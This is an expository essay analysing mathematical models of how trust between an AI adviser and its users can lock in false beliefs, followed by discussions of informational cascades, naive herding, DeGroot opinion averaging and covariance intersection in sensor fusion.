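Qiu and colleagues model chatbot use as a network of one AI adviser and N − 1 human users. The adviser trusts each user's report to degree λ₁, which represents how strongly the developers train the system on people's preferences. Each user trusts the adviser to degree λ₂. The users don't communicate with one another.

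Suppose the adviser claims one unit of precision. Each user counts it as λ₂ and includes it in the next report. The adviser counts each of those reports at λ₁, so the original unit comes back from all the users together as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, one unit comes back as four. With both at 0.05, it comes back as a quarter. A trip takes two rounds, so the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the tipping point is

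(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

In this network the estimates converge to the truth at the tipping point as well as below it.

Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly easy to meet. With N = 101, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, so the people and the AI system could each discount the other's claims almost tenfold and still lock in. But they warn in a footnote that larger groups don't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. They suggest, for example, that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

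That footnote matters because how λ₁ falls as N rises determines whether a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is far past the tipping point or safely below it. If the adviser treats all its users together as one witness, for example, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1). The number of users cancels out, and the group locks in only if λ₂ is above 1, which means that people trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. The paper gives no measured value for either kind of trust, and its simulations with language models and study of chat logs don't supply one.

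Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model to one person merely shrinks the echo chamber to that person, since lock-in can occur with any number of agents. This is true, but lock-in requires much more trust when there is only one user. The condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so either the user must trust the model more than their own evidence, or the model must give the user's claims more than full credit. In their example with a hundred users, trust of a little over 0.1 on each side was enough.

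### Two limits instead of one

Above the tipping point, beliefs in the one-adviser network usually don't settle on a single value. Late in the process, nearly all of a user's claimed precision comes from the adviser's last report, so the user repeats what the adviser believed one round earlier. The adviser likewise repeats what the users believed one round earlier, which is what the adviser believed two rounds earlier. The adviser and the users therefore keep swapping two beliefs every round.

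This is easy to check with one user. Suppose both kinds of trust are 2, the true value is 0, the adviser's first reading is 1, and every other reading is 0. The adviser's estimate then approaches 1/3 in odd rounds and 1/6 in even rounds, while the user's approaches 1/6 in odd rounds and 1/3 in even rounds. Neither estimate settles or reaches 0.

The two beliefs can differ greatly in quality. Suppose there are 100 users, everyone trusts at face value, and the adviser takes its own readings, as every agent does in the general equations. In odd rounds, about a third of the adviser's estimate comes from its own first reading, because all 100 users have sent that reading back, and the estimate is as accurate as 9 independent readings. In even rounds, the users' first readings dominate, and the estimate is as accurate as 106 independent readings.

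Near the tipping point, the swing between the two limits is too small to notice. With one user and both kinds of trust at 1.05, the limits typically differ by 0.005, while the typical error is 0.11. These settings give a value of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ very close to 1.1, where the simulated estimates of Qiu and colleagues appeared to converge on one false value.

The swapping comes from the strict back-and-forth between adviser and users, which gives W two eigenvalues of the same size and opposite sign. Economists often exclude such networks. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) model AI systems that retrain on a society's beliefs. They assume that the network is primitive, which means that from some round on, everyone's opinion reaches everyone, including its owner. They note that this rules out oscillating beliefs. If the adviser gave some weight to its own previous belief, the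 network would be primitive and the two limits would merge into one.

So the claim that the one-adviser group never reaches the truth still holds, but "lock-in" has a slightly odd meaning here. Everyone changes their mind every round, but further evidence changes neither of the two beliefs.

### Gaps in the statement and the proof

The main result holds for the aggregate mean, which is the quantity used in the proof, but the preprint states the theorem for the private mean, the average of an agent's own readings. As worded, the theorem implies that the private mean has no chance of converging to the truth when the spectral radius is above 1. But the private mean doesn't depend on what others report, so by the law of large numbers it converges to the truth whomever the agent trusts.

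The proof is partly a sketch. It approximates several quantities and treats the group's errors almost as if they belonged to a single agent. It also contains a mistake. In its formula, the influence of round k on the final belief shrinks roughly like 1/ρ^(1 + 2 + … + k), but the correct rate is roughly 1/ρ^k, as the notebook example shows. At ρ = 2 and k = 3, the formula gives roughly 1/64 instead of 1/8. The mistake exaggerates how much the earliest rounds dominate, but it doesn't affect the conclusion, which requires only that their influence doesn't vanish. That remains true at the correct rate.

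The last step of the proof is that the error has zero probability of being exactly zero at any given time. This is true of any estimate whose errors follow a smooth probability curve, including the average of a million good readings, so it cannot distinguish a group that locks in from one that learns. In a group that locks in, unlike one that learns, the variance of the error stays above zero forever. The proof also includes this claim, and the exact calculation confirms it.

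One part of the theorem is wrong. Qiu and colleagues add that if W is invertible (another matrix can undo its effect) and its spectral radius is above 1, then all the agents fail to reach the truth. Two people who never talk to each other can be a counterexample. One hears her own echo at weight 2, and the other hears his at weight 0.5. Their trust matrix is invertible and has a spectral radius of 2, but the second person reaches the truth. An agent fails if it belongs to a loop with an amplification factor above 1, or hears from such a loop, directly or through others. This is true of every agent in the one-adviser network, so the result for that network stands.

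### What happens when trust falls

Because the agents in this model keep all their own readings, they can end a lock-in at once by cutting off trust. If they all stop listening to one another after round 100, every wᵢⱼ is 0 in the next round, and the updating rule gives each agent its private belief, the average of its 101 readings. An agent that claimed a precision of 2.5 × 10³⁰ one round earlier now correctly claims 101, and its estimate is better than in any earlier round.

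Suppose that Ana, with her notebook and w = 2, throws away each reading after adding it to her aggregate belief. If she discovers the mistake after ten rounds and burns the notebook, her estimate still has a claimed precision of 2,036, and she cannot tell how much of that precision is echo. If she accepts that figure, she needs 2,036 new readings to move halfway to the right answer. Her best course is to discard the estimate and start measuring again, but to do that she has to know that her confidence is worthless.

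The irreversible step, then, is losing the original evidence. An office can correct a mistaken consensus in an afternoon if everyone can still open the files, but it may never recover if it kept only the minutes of its meetings. The model describes a group that keeps its evidence, but people often don't, since they tend to remember a conclusion for longer than the reasons for it.

A partial cut in trust also works, though more slowly, if it takes the group below the tipping point. In the one-adviser network, only the product of λ₁ and λ₂ matters, so either side can make a large enough cut alone. For example, if 100 users trust the adviser at λ₂ = 0.5, the developers can take the group below the tipping point by keeping λ₁ under 0.02, even if the users' trust doesn't change.

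### Trust that changes gradually

Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where trust changes only a little from round to round. They prove that lock-in still follows if the spectral radius always stays above some fixed number greater than 1, all non-zero trust values stay between fixed limits, and the agents' relative influence shifts slowly.

The model also covers an adviser whose users differ. Each user has their own level of trust in the adviser, the adviser has its own level of trust in each user, and both can drift. The product of these two trust values, added up over all users, replaces (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this total stays above some fixed number greater than 1 and the trust values drift slowly enough, the group locks in. A few devoted users can therefore keep the whole network above the tipping point, even if most users barely listen. For example, if ten of 100 users trust the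 adviser fully and it trusts each of them at 0.11, those ten alone bring the total to 1.1.

This derivation has the same gap as the previous one, because the general theorem requires primitive matrices and the one-adviser network is not primitive. The conclusion still holds if trust drifts slowly, as looking at every second round shows. Over each pair of rounds, the adviser's claimed precision is multiplied by more than 1, while new readings add only a steadily growing amount, so the early errors keep their influence.

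Another special case, in which every agent receives the same total amount of trust, is defined inconsistently. The paper uses a left stochastic matrix, whose columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix has a spectral radius of exactly 1, but the paper requires a spectral radius above 1. Columns that each add up to the same number above 1 would meet this requirement. Qiu and colleagues concede that equal influence is unrealistic for social media, where a few accounts have most of the audience.

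Neither version covers trust that reacts to events. People might trust a chatbot less after it misleads them, or more as everyone around them comes to agree with it. Trust that falls quickly enough ends the lock-in, while trust that rises with agreement could push a group that starts below the tipping point past it. The equations would need a rule for how trust responds, and the paper doesn't propose one.

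### Assumptions that are open to doubt

The model's agents accept any claim, however extreme. After ten rounds with w = 2, Ana accepts a report as equivalent to more than a thousand readings, although nobody could have taken more than nine by the time it was written. Checking reports against the number of readings possible would prevent this.

Suppose an agent always treats everything it hears, combined, as at most c times as precise as its own readings. Its own readings then make up at least 1/(1 + c) of its estimate, and errors from the previous round carry over with a weight of at most c/(1 + c). Because that weight is below 1, old errors fade round by round, while the error from the agent's own readings shrinks towards zero. If everyone follows this rule, the whole group reaches the truth however much its members trust one another. In a group of 101 people with similar tapes, c = 100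 is a natural limit, since the other hundred cannot have taken more than a hundred times as many readings as one person.

Lock-in in this model therefore requires claimed confidence to grow without limit and listeners to keep believing it. In actual conversation, claimed confidence has a rough limit, because nobody can sound much surer than "certain". But that limit helps only if people keep gathering evidence of their own and giving it due weight.

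The agents also never check anyone's track record, including their own. After a hundred rounds at w = 2, the average of Ana's own readings has a typical error of 0.1, but it typically differs from her aggregate belief by 0.57. This gap is more than five times the typical error, so comparing her average with her belief would often give her good reason to distrust the notebook. At w = 1.1, the typical gap after a hundred rounds is only about twice the typical error, so she would take longer to notice the problem. In the result of Kearns, Roth and Ryu, learners find out how much weight a report deserves by comparing past reports with the right answers. Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no known right answer to compare with, and for those it is easier to defend the assumption that agents never check.

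Finally, nobody in the model suspects a loop. In the one-adviser network, the echo would disappear if users subtracted their own contributions from the adviser's reports and the adviser subtracted its own from the users' reports, because a reading can return only along a link it has already travelled. Among three people who all talk to each other, subtraction isn't enough. Ana can subtract what she told Ben from what he tells her, but her reading may still reach her through the carpenter, who heard it from Ben. An ordinary user couldn't do the subtraction in any case, since a chatbot's answer doesn't show how much of it came from that user or from people who had already asked the same chatbot.

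Models with other assumptions can also have a tipping point. In Bos and Bosi's model, errors grow or shrink instead of confidence. People get part of their information from AI systems and part from each other. Resharing magnifies errors, checking removes some of them, and the AI retrains on society's average error. Suppose half of what people take in comes from AI and each round of resharing multiplies errors by 1.3. By their equations, errors then die out only if checking removes more than about 13 per cent of them per round. Bos and Bosi also study filtering AI output before it reaches people as a second way to limit errors. Their equations are an approximation that holds when errors are small, so they can show that errors begin to grow, but not how large the errors become.

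Checking removes errors from circulation in Bos and Bosi's model. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, every agent already checks the facts in every round, but above the tipping point this makes no lasting difference because new readings get too little weight relative to the precision the group has already claimed. The runaway could not happen if people passed on estimates without any claim of precision and averaged them with weights that add up to one. The outcome under such rules is milder. In a model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), which includes an AI aggregator, any consensus is still a weighted average of what people observed at the start.

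## Herding: following what others chose

People often see only what others do, not what they think or how sure they are. A diner sees which restaurant is full, but not why the other diners chose it. In 1992, two papers showed that perfectly rational people in this position can all make the same wrong choice. One was by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. The other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), named the idea an informational cascade. In a cascade, a person who has watched earlier choices does best to copy them, whatever their own evidence shows.

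### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version of the model, the town's well is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each tests the water once, in private, with a kit that is right 60 per cent of the time. Each then drinks from the well or walks to the river. They can see what every earlier newcomer did, but not the test results, and nobody learns whether the water made anyone ill. A newcomer who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

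Ana arrives first and can rely only on her kit. She drinks, so Ben can infer that her kit showed "safe". If his shows "safe" too, he drinks. If it shows "unsafe", the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ben drinks. The carpenter, who arrives third, knows that Ana's kit showed "safe" and that Ben's probably did. Given their choices, the chance that the well is safe is 63 per cent by Bayes' rule. If the carpenter's kit shows "unsafe", the chance falls to 53 per cent, which is still more than half, so the carpenter drinks.

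The fourth newcomer learns nothing from the carpenter's choice, because the carpenter would have drunk from the well no matter what the kit showed. She is therefore in the same position as the carpenter, and so is everyone after her. A thousand people may end up drinking from the well because of two tests, or one test and a coin flip. If Ana and Ben had made opposite choices, their results would have cancelled out and the carpenter would have started from scratch, as Ana did.

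### How often the herd is wrong

Suppose the well is unsafe and each kit is right with probability p. Ana and Ben both drink if both kits are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². They also both drink if only Ana's kit is wrong and Ben's coin sends him to the well, which has probability p(1 − p)/2. Together these come to (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. With probability p(1 − p) they choose differently and the next pair starts again, so we divide by 1 − p(1 − p). The chance of a wrong herd is therefore

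(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The last column of the table shows what happens if people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own kit instead of tossing a coin.

| Kit is right | One person alone is wrong | Herd is wrong (coin toss) | Herd is wrong (own kit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

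When each test is right 60 per cent of the time, watching the whole town lowers a late arrival's chance of error by only three percentage points. If the newcomers had posted their results on a board, the majority result of the first hundred tests would have been wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that under the coin-toss rule people always gain less than half the accuracy they could have gained by sharing their evidence.

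Herds form quickly. After ten newcomers, the chance that none has started is below 0.1 per cent. The outcome also depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Everyone drinks if the first four kits would show "safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe", but nobody does if the same results would come in the reverse order.

A slightly better-informed leader can make a wrong herd more likely. If Ana's kit is right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent, Ben and everyone else always copy her. The whole town then relies on one test, and the chance of a wrong herd rises from 37 to 39 per cent. According to the survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which prevents this problem.

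### Evidence strong enough to break ranks

The carpenter ignored the kit because it was weak. Suppose that occasionally a chemist moves to town with equipment that can make her 95 per cent sure. She will trust her own result over a herd that is only 63 per cent likely to be right. Later newcomers will realise she had a strong reason if she walks to the river, and they can be more confident in the well if she drinks from it.

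A rational person will still follow the herd once its choices outweigh her strongest private evidence, but by then the herd is unlikely to be wrong. Eyster and Rabin (2010) show in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that if both answers are equally likely at the start, a rational person has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong one. If the strongest private evidence makes someone 95 per cent sure, a wrong herd can form at most about 5 per cent of the time.

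This limit is lower when the best private evidence is stronger. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) distinguished bounded from unbounded private evidence. Evidence is bounded if nobody can ever be more than some fixed percentage sure on their own, such as 95 per cent. It is unbounded if there is always some chance, however small, of evidence stronger than any given level. They proved that rational people who want the same thing eventually learn the truth if evidence is unbounded, but that a wrong herd can last for ever if it is bounded.

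No one could check this condition in practice because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey, observers cannot distinguish extremely rare, very strong evidence from evidence that never occurs. If a sufficiently well-equipped chemist arrives once in a million newcomers, the town is certain to find out about the well eventually, but everyone in a wrong herd may die before that happens. For some kinds of unbounded evidence, the average wait until the last wrong choice is infinite.

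Smith and Sørensen also considered people with different preferences. When preferences differ, choices can stay divided forever, and people may be unable to learn anything clear from past choices, even though they keep using their own evidence. Someone looking for uniform opinions would therefore miss this failure to learn.

Whether a herd forms also depends on how much each choice can reveal. If every newcomer announced an exact probability, the next could work out what the kit had shown, and no information would be lost. Adding a few options doesn't always help. Suppose the kits are right 70 per cent of the time, and each newcomer announces a number, where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe. Each then receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between that number and the truth. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, Ana follows her kit and her expected penalty is 0.30. If ½ is also allowed, she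 chooses it whatever her kit shows, because the penalty is then only 0.25. Nobody learns anything from her announcement, and everyone after her says ½ too. With five evenly spaced options, she would say ¾ or ¼ and reveal her result.

Banerjee's model is an exception in which finer choices don't help. People look for a single point on a line and are rewarded only for choosing it exactly. Someone who thinks an earlier person may have found the point gains nothing by choosing one nearby, so people copy exactly. They can therefore herd on a wrong point even though they have infinitely many to choose from.

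### Why a careful herd is fragile

Claimed confidence can grow without limit in the model of Qiu and colleagues, but in a cascade of careful reasoners it stops growing as soon as the copying starts. The thousandth drinker knows that the herd is based on Ana's and Ben's choices. Before testing the water, this drinker therefore puts the chance that the well is safe at 63 per cent, just as the carpenter did. This confidence is justified because such herds are right 63 per cent of the time.

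A little evidence is therefore enough to break the herd. Suppose an official tests the water in the town square with an ordinary kit, and the kit shows "unsafe". The chance that the well is safe falls to 53 per cent. If the next newcomer's kit also shows "unsafe", the chance falls to 43 per cent and she walks to the river. If her kit shows "safe", she drinks from the well. Her choice again depends on her own evidence, so others can learn from what she does. Three "unsafe" results in a row in the square would send everyone to the river, even if a million people had been drinking from the well.

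Even a rumour of change can have this effect. If there were a one-in-four chance that a flood had reset the well to even odds of being good or bad, the next newcomer would follow her own kit's result.

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in their original paper that people end up in the correct herd if public evidence keeps arriving, even rarely. If kits are right 75 per cent of the time and there are no public tests, the probability that the correct herd is in place by the thousandth newcomer is 0.81. This rises to 0.86 with one public test per thousand newcomers, on average, and to 0.98 with ten.

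They cite a New Mexico village as a possible real case. The share of its growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The sudden reversal is consistent with a fragile herd, but also with the simpler explanation that people tried the corn and didn't like it.

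A careful herd has at most the weakest of the three strengths of irreversibility. It is self-sustaining only while all new evidence stays private, so that every newcomer still tests the water but nobody else learns the result. It is not evidence-proof, because three tests can reverse it. It is also not permanent, because the town could start posting test results, or ask the first fifty newcomers to choose before seeing what the others did.

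### Followers who take every choice at face value

All this assumes that people notice when others are copying, but Eyster and Rabin study followers who don't. Each follower understands that earlier people had evidence, but forgets that those people were also watching others. If a hundred people in a row have gone to the same restaurant, a naive follower infers a hundred pieces of evidence in its favour, where a careful reasoner would infer about two.

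In the town, naive and careful newcomers make the same choices as long as nobody tests the water in public. Both copy when one option is ahead by two or more, so a wrong herd is equally likely with either. But they differ greatly in how sure they are. If test kits are right 60 per cent of the time, a careful newcomer who sees twenty people drinking is still 63 per cent sure that the well is safe, while a naive one puts the odds at 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1.

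Public tests affect naive and careful newcomers differently. After a thousand people have drunk from the well, naive newcomers won't start relying on their own kits again until about a thousand "unsafe" results have come in, and each new drinker counts as another "safe" result. If the kits are right 75 per cent of the time, a public test of an unsafe well still shows "safe" a quarter of the time, so on average it takes two tests to offset each new drinker. With careful newcomers, one test per hundred newcomers was enough to establish the correct herd 98 per cent of the time.

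A naive herd is therefore self-sustaining under any realistic rate of public testing, and it soon becomes evidence-proof. It isn't permanent, because anyone who realises that the others were copying can treat the same thousand choices as only two independent pieces of evidence.

Naive followers can also go wrong where careful ones never would. In Eyster and Rabin's main model, private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, and each person's choice reveals exactly how sure they are. A careful reasoner needs only the last person's belief, which already contains all the earlier evidence. A naive one adds up everyone's beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If Ana chooses first and Ben second, the third person counts Ana's evidence twice, once from her choice and once from Ben's, which already reflects it. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times.

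In symbols, let eⱼ be the strength of person j's own evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds it gives. Person t's belief, on the same scale, is

bₜ = eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + 2eₜ₋₂ + 4eₜ₋₃ + … + 2^(t − 2) e₁

The first person's evidence gets half the total weight, the second's a quarter and the third's an eighth. Ana's readings had the same weights when she gave her notebook a weight of 2. People who take every report at face value can therefore overweight early evidence as much as one person who gives her own notebook double weight, because each of them hears the same evidence from many others.

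Suppose Ana's evidence favours the wrong answer by 4 to 1, and each of the next nine people has evidence that favours the right one by 2 to 1. Their combined evidence makes the right answer 128 times as likely as the wrong one. But a naive tenth person puts the odds at 2²⁵⁶ to 1 (a 78-digit number) in favour of the wrong answer.

Eyster and Rabin simulated this process with evidence of widely varying strength. The naive followers became fully confident in the wrong answer about 11 per cent of the time. Among careful reasoners, the tenth person was at least 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer only 0.2 per cent of the time. The naive followers were still right more often than people judging alone, whose evidence pointed the wrong way a quarter of the time. The harm comes from their misplaced certainty. If the penalty for an answer is the fourth power of its distance from the truth, naive followers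 lose about 1/9 on average, while someone who ignored the evidence and always answered "50 per cent" would lose 1/16.

The beliefs of people in a naive herd also move predictably, tending to rise when they are above 50 per cent and fall when they are below it. This violates the martingale property, which the beliefs of careful people in a cascade satisfy. A test of predictable movement, such as the score that He and colleagues use, could therefore detect a naive herd while it is forming but would miss a careful one.

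If many naive followers in a row are more than 90 but less than 99 per cent sure of something, it is probably false. So much apparent agreement should have made them certain long ago, and only a steady run of private evidence against the belief could have kept them from becoming certain.

In another version, three people take turns forever, and each gets new private evidence every turn. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two. Eyster and Rabin prove that if all three are naive, they can still become increasingly certain of the wrong answer. As in the model of Qiu and colleagues, the group can stay wrong despite endless private evidence.

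DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) described a similar mistake, persuasion bias, in which people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In their model, people talk repeatedly to the same contacts and treat each conversation as new information, so a person's influence depends partly on how well connected they are, as well as on how much they know. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) group this model with Eyster and Rabin's because people in both neglect redundancy. They also note that rational people should usually imitate much less than one might expect, and sometimes do the opposite of what others did, because so much of the crowd's behaviour is already imitation.

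### Slightly wrong ideas about other people

A herd can become overconfident by slightly overestimating how many of its members chose independently. This is a much smaller mistake than treating a thousand choices as a thousand independent tests, which few people would do. Suppose every drinker after Ben is copying, but newcomers think that one person in a hundred ignores the crowd and goes by the kit alone. They would expect a few people to walk to the river, and slightly more if the well were unsafe. Since nobody does, each new drinker raises their estimate of the odds that the well is safe by about 0.2 per cent. After roughly 2,000 more drinkers, the town is 99 per cent sure that the well is safe, a belief that is false 37 per cent of the time.

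If some people really do act independently, their choices can correct a false belief. Suppose the newcomers think that one person in ten relies only on a test kit that is right 60 per cent of the time, and that everyone else drinks from the well because the town is almost certain it is safe. They expect 4 per cent of people to choose the river if the well is safe and 6 per cent if it is unsafe. If the well is unsafe and they are right about the one in ten, 6 per cent choose the river and the town gradually discovers its mistake. But if they have slightly overestimated the share of independent people, and the true share is below about one in twelve, fewer than 5 per cent choose the river. That is closer to what they expect from a safe well, so the false belief grows stronger.

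Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, developed a general version of this test for a group that is already almost certain of a false belief. The belief is stable if the members' mistaken model makes what they then see look, on average, more likely under that belief than under the truth. They also show that people whose model is close enough to correct still learn the truth, provided there are only a few possible answers and some choices continue to reveal private evidence. In the town, for example, mistaking one in eleven for one in ten would do no lasting harm.

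*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) models people who watch the choices of others with different tastes and are slightly wrong about how common each taste is. When a question has a continuous range of answers, even a tiny mistake of this kind can lead everyone to become certain of the same answer, regardless of the truth. The mistake shifts everyone's belief a little, which changes their choices. Others then misread those choices in the same way, and the belief can drift a long way. Frick and colleagues suggest simplifying the question, because people learn more reliably when they have fewer possibilities to tell apart.

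The harm from a mistake depends on what the group is trying to work out as well as on the size of the mistake. A group deciding whether a well is safe has some margin for error, but a group estimating exactly how much arsenic the water contains may have none.

### A bias that everyone shares

A group can also agree on something false because its members all receive the same distorted evidence. *The Fixed-Point of Distrust* (Zhou, 2026) models people who learn from the news how often institutions fail. The outlets report some successes as failures but never the reverse. People take the reports at face value and average their beliefs with those of their neighbours.

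If institutions fail 10 per cent of the time and outlets report a fifth of successes as failures, then 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 per cent of reports describe a failure. Everyone ends up believing that the failure rate is 28 per cent, whatever they believed at first. In general, for a true failure rate θ and a misreporting rate ε, the shared belief approaches

θ + ε(1 − θ)

This limit is correct, but some of the surrounding claims are not. Each new report counts for less as reports accumulate, so the gap between beliefs and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of reports each person has received, rather than exponentially, as Zhou says. Under the paper's own updating rule, paying extra attention to bad news changes the final belief as well as the speed, although Zhou says it affects only the speed. If people count each reported failure one and a half times, they end up at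 37 per cent instead of 28. If outlets also report a share η of failures as successes, the limit should be θ + ε(1 − θ) − ηθ, which differs from the paper's formula.

This false consensus comes from distorted reports rather than deference, since someone who read the same news without following anyone else would also reach 28 per cent. The belief still responds to the facts, although Zhou describes the pessimism as arising "regardless of objective truth". If the real failure rate doubled to 20 per cent, the shared belief would eventually rise to 36 per cent. The remedy is to correct the reports. People would then move back towards 10 per cent, but slowly, because they would still be averaging in the old reports. They would be halfway there, at 19 per cent, once they had read as many accurate reports as distorted ones.

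## Averaging opinions, with and without an AI aggregator

Eyster and Rabin's naive followers become far too certain because they add up what they hear. People who average what they hear also count some evidence many times, but the consequences are milder. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of averaging in 1974.

### A three-person consensus

In DeGroot's model, everyone starts with an opinion. In each round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions others held one round earlier, which may include their own. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on person j, the rule is

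pᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)

The weights never change, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ana reads 200 cm, Ben 203 cm and the carpenter 204 cm, and nobody measures again. Ana averages Ben's and the carpenter's opinions, Ben copies Ana, and the carpenter copies Ben. These weights come from an example in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010).

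| Round | Ana | Ben | Carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200.0 | 203.0 | 204.0 |
| 1 | 203.5 | 200.0 | 203.0 |
| 2 | 201.5 | 203.5 | 200.0 |
| 3 | 201.8 | 201.5 | 203.5 |
| 5 | 201.6 | 202.5 | 201.8 |
| 10 | 202.0 | 202.1 | 201.9 |

They settle on 202.0 cm. This is a fixed weighted average of the three starting opinions, and we can find each person's weight, or influence, without running the rounds. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. Only Ben listens to Ana, and he gives her full weight, so her influence equals his. Only Ana listens to the carpenter, and she gives him half weight, so he has half her influence. The three influences must add up to 1, so Ana and Ben have 2/5 each and the carpenter has 1/5, which gives 0.4 × 200 + 0.4 × 203 + 0.2 × 204 = 202.0.

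These shares depend on who listens to whom, not on who has the better tape. If the carpenter's tape is as good as Ben's, the best estimate is 203.1 cm, with a typical error of 0.67 cm. The consensus has a larger typical error, 0.92 cm, because Ana's poor reading counts as much as Ben's good one.

Averaging can be exactly right for one round. If people's opinions come from independent readings, weighting each one by its precision follows Bayes' rule. Golub and Jackson explain that people go wrong by using the same weights in later rounds, when the opinions they hear already draw on some of the same readings.

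Some groups never settle. If the carpenter copied Ana instead of Ben, the two men would share one opinion and keep swapping it with Ana's forever, as the adviser and its users swap beliefs in the one-adviser network.

### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson study such a group as it grows, assuming everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero. Each person's error is weighted by their influence in the consensus, so the errors cancel out only if no one person keeps a noticeable share of the influence.

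If attention is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. In a hypothetical town whose houses stand in a circle, each resident averages four opinions: their own, those of their two next-door neighbours, and the mayor's. The mayor averages everyone's opinion, including their own. Counting oneself as a contact, each of the n residents has four contacts and the mayor has n + 1, so the mayor's influence is (n + 1)/(5n + 1). This falls towards a fifth as the town grows, so the consensus is never more accurate than the average of 25 independent readings. If the residents ignored the mayor, the consensus of a million residents would be as accurate as the average of a million readings.

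This mayor gives every resident an equal hearing, but in the first round the mayor's own reading gets a quarter of the weight in everyone's opinion. The mayor then hears that reading back from the whole town and passes it on again. If the mayor had said nothing at first and then announced the average of the residents' opinions, the town would have reached the plain average of their readings.

More generally, a growing society can't reach the truth if everyone outside a group of fixed size gives that group at least some fixed weight, even indirectly. Golub and Jackson also note that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy. For example, a town where everyone copies the mayor agrees after one round, even if the mayor is wrong.

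People who start with no opinion can also concentrate influence. In the model of *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), a starting opinion gains weight from each uninformed person it reaches before any other opinion does. Suppose ten people stand in a line and only the first three have measured the table. The other seven all hear the third person's reading first, so by the paper's approximation that reading gets a little over 80 per cent of the weight. So a network that would pool everyone's readings if each person had one may fail to do so when many people have none.

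### Averaging confidence as well

Each new opinion in DeGroot's model is a weighted average of existing opinions, so opinions always stay between the lowest and highest starting opinions. For the same reason, a trust matrix whose rows each add up to 1 has a spectral radius of exactly 1.

The estimates in the model of Qiu and colleagues are also weighted averages, but the claimed precision keeps growing because the agents add up the precisions they hear. If they averaged the precisions with weights that sum to one, nobody could claim more precision than the most confident person in the group had claimed, however often a reading came back.

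Engineers use this remedy for networks of sensors. Robots that share their position estimates face Ana and Ben's problem. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other an estimate, each time combining it with their own as if the two were independent, and calls the result circular reasoning. The usual safeguard is covariance intersection. For estimates m₁ and m₂ with precisions p₁ and p₂, the engineer picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

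combined precision = ωp₁ + (1 − ω)p₂

combined estimate = [ωp₁m₁ + (1 − ω)p₂m₂] / combined precision

If neither sensor overstates its precision, the combined estimate doesn't either, whatever the unknown correlation between their errors. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) describes avoiding double counting as the method's main property.

Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example with two sensors that each report a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the combined variance is 0.5. If one sensor is repeating the other, the combined variance is still 1. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives 1 in both cases, which is correct for the repeated reading but twice the correct value for the independent sensors.

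For a single quantity such as the length of a table, putting all the weight on the better estimate gives the most precise result. Ben would keep his own reading, with a precision of 1. That is less than the 1.25 he and Ana could have had, but it avoids the large overstatement in the 12.5 he claimed after ten updates. The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one has a precision of 1 from east to west but only 0.25 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With ω = ½, the combined precision is 0.625 in both directions. That is well above the 0.25 each sensor had in its weak direction, but below the 1.25 that independent sensors would have supported.

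This caution can be excessive. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) works through a case in which the method's error bound is "very conservative". Engineers can do better if they know something about the overlap, but *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes the various cases of partial knowledge as active research areas. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, when possible, robots send each other what their latest measurements added rather than their whole estimate. It also recommends checking whether actual errors match the claimed precision, which the agents of Qiu and colleagues never do.

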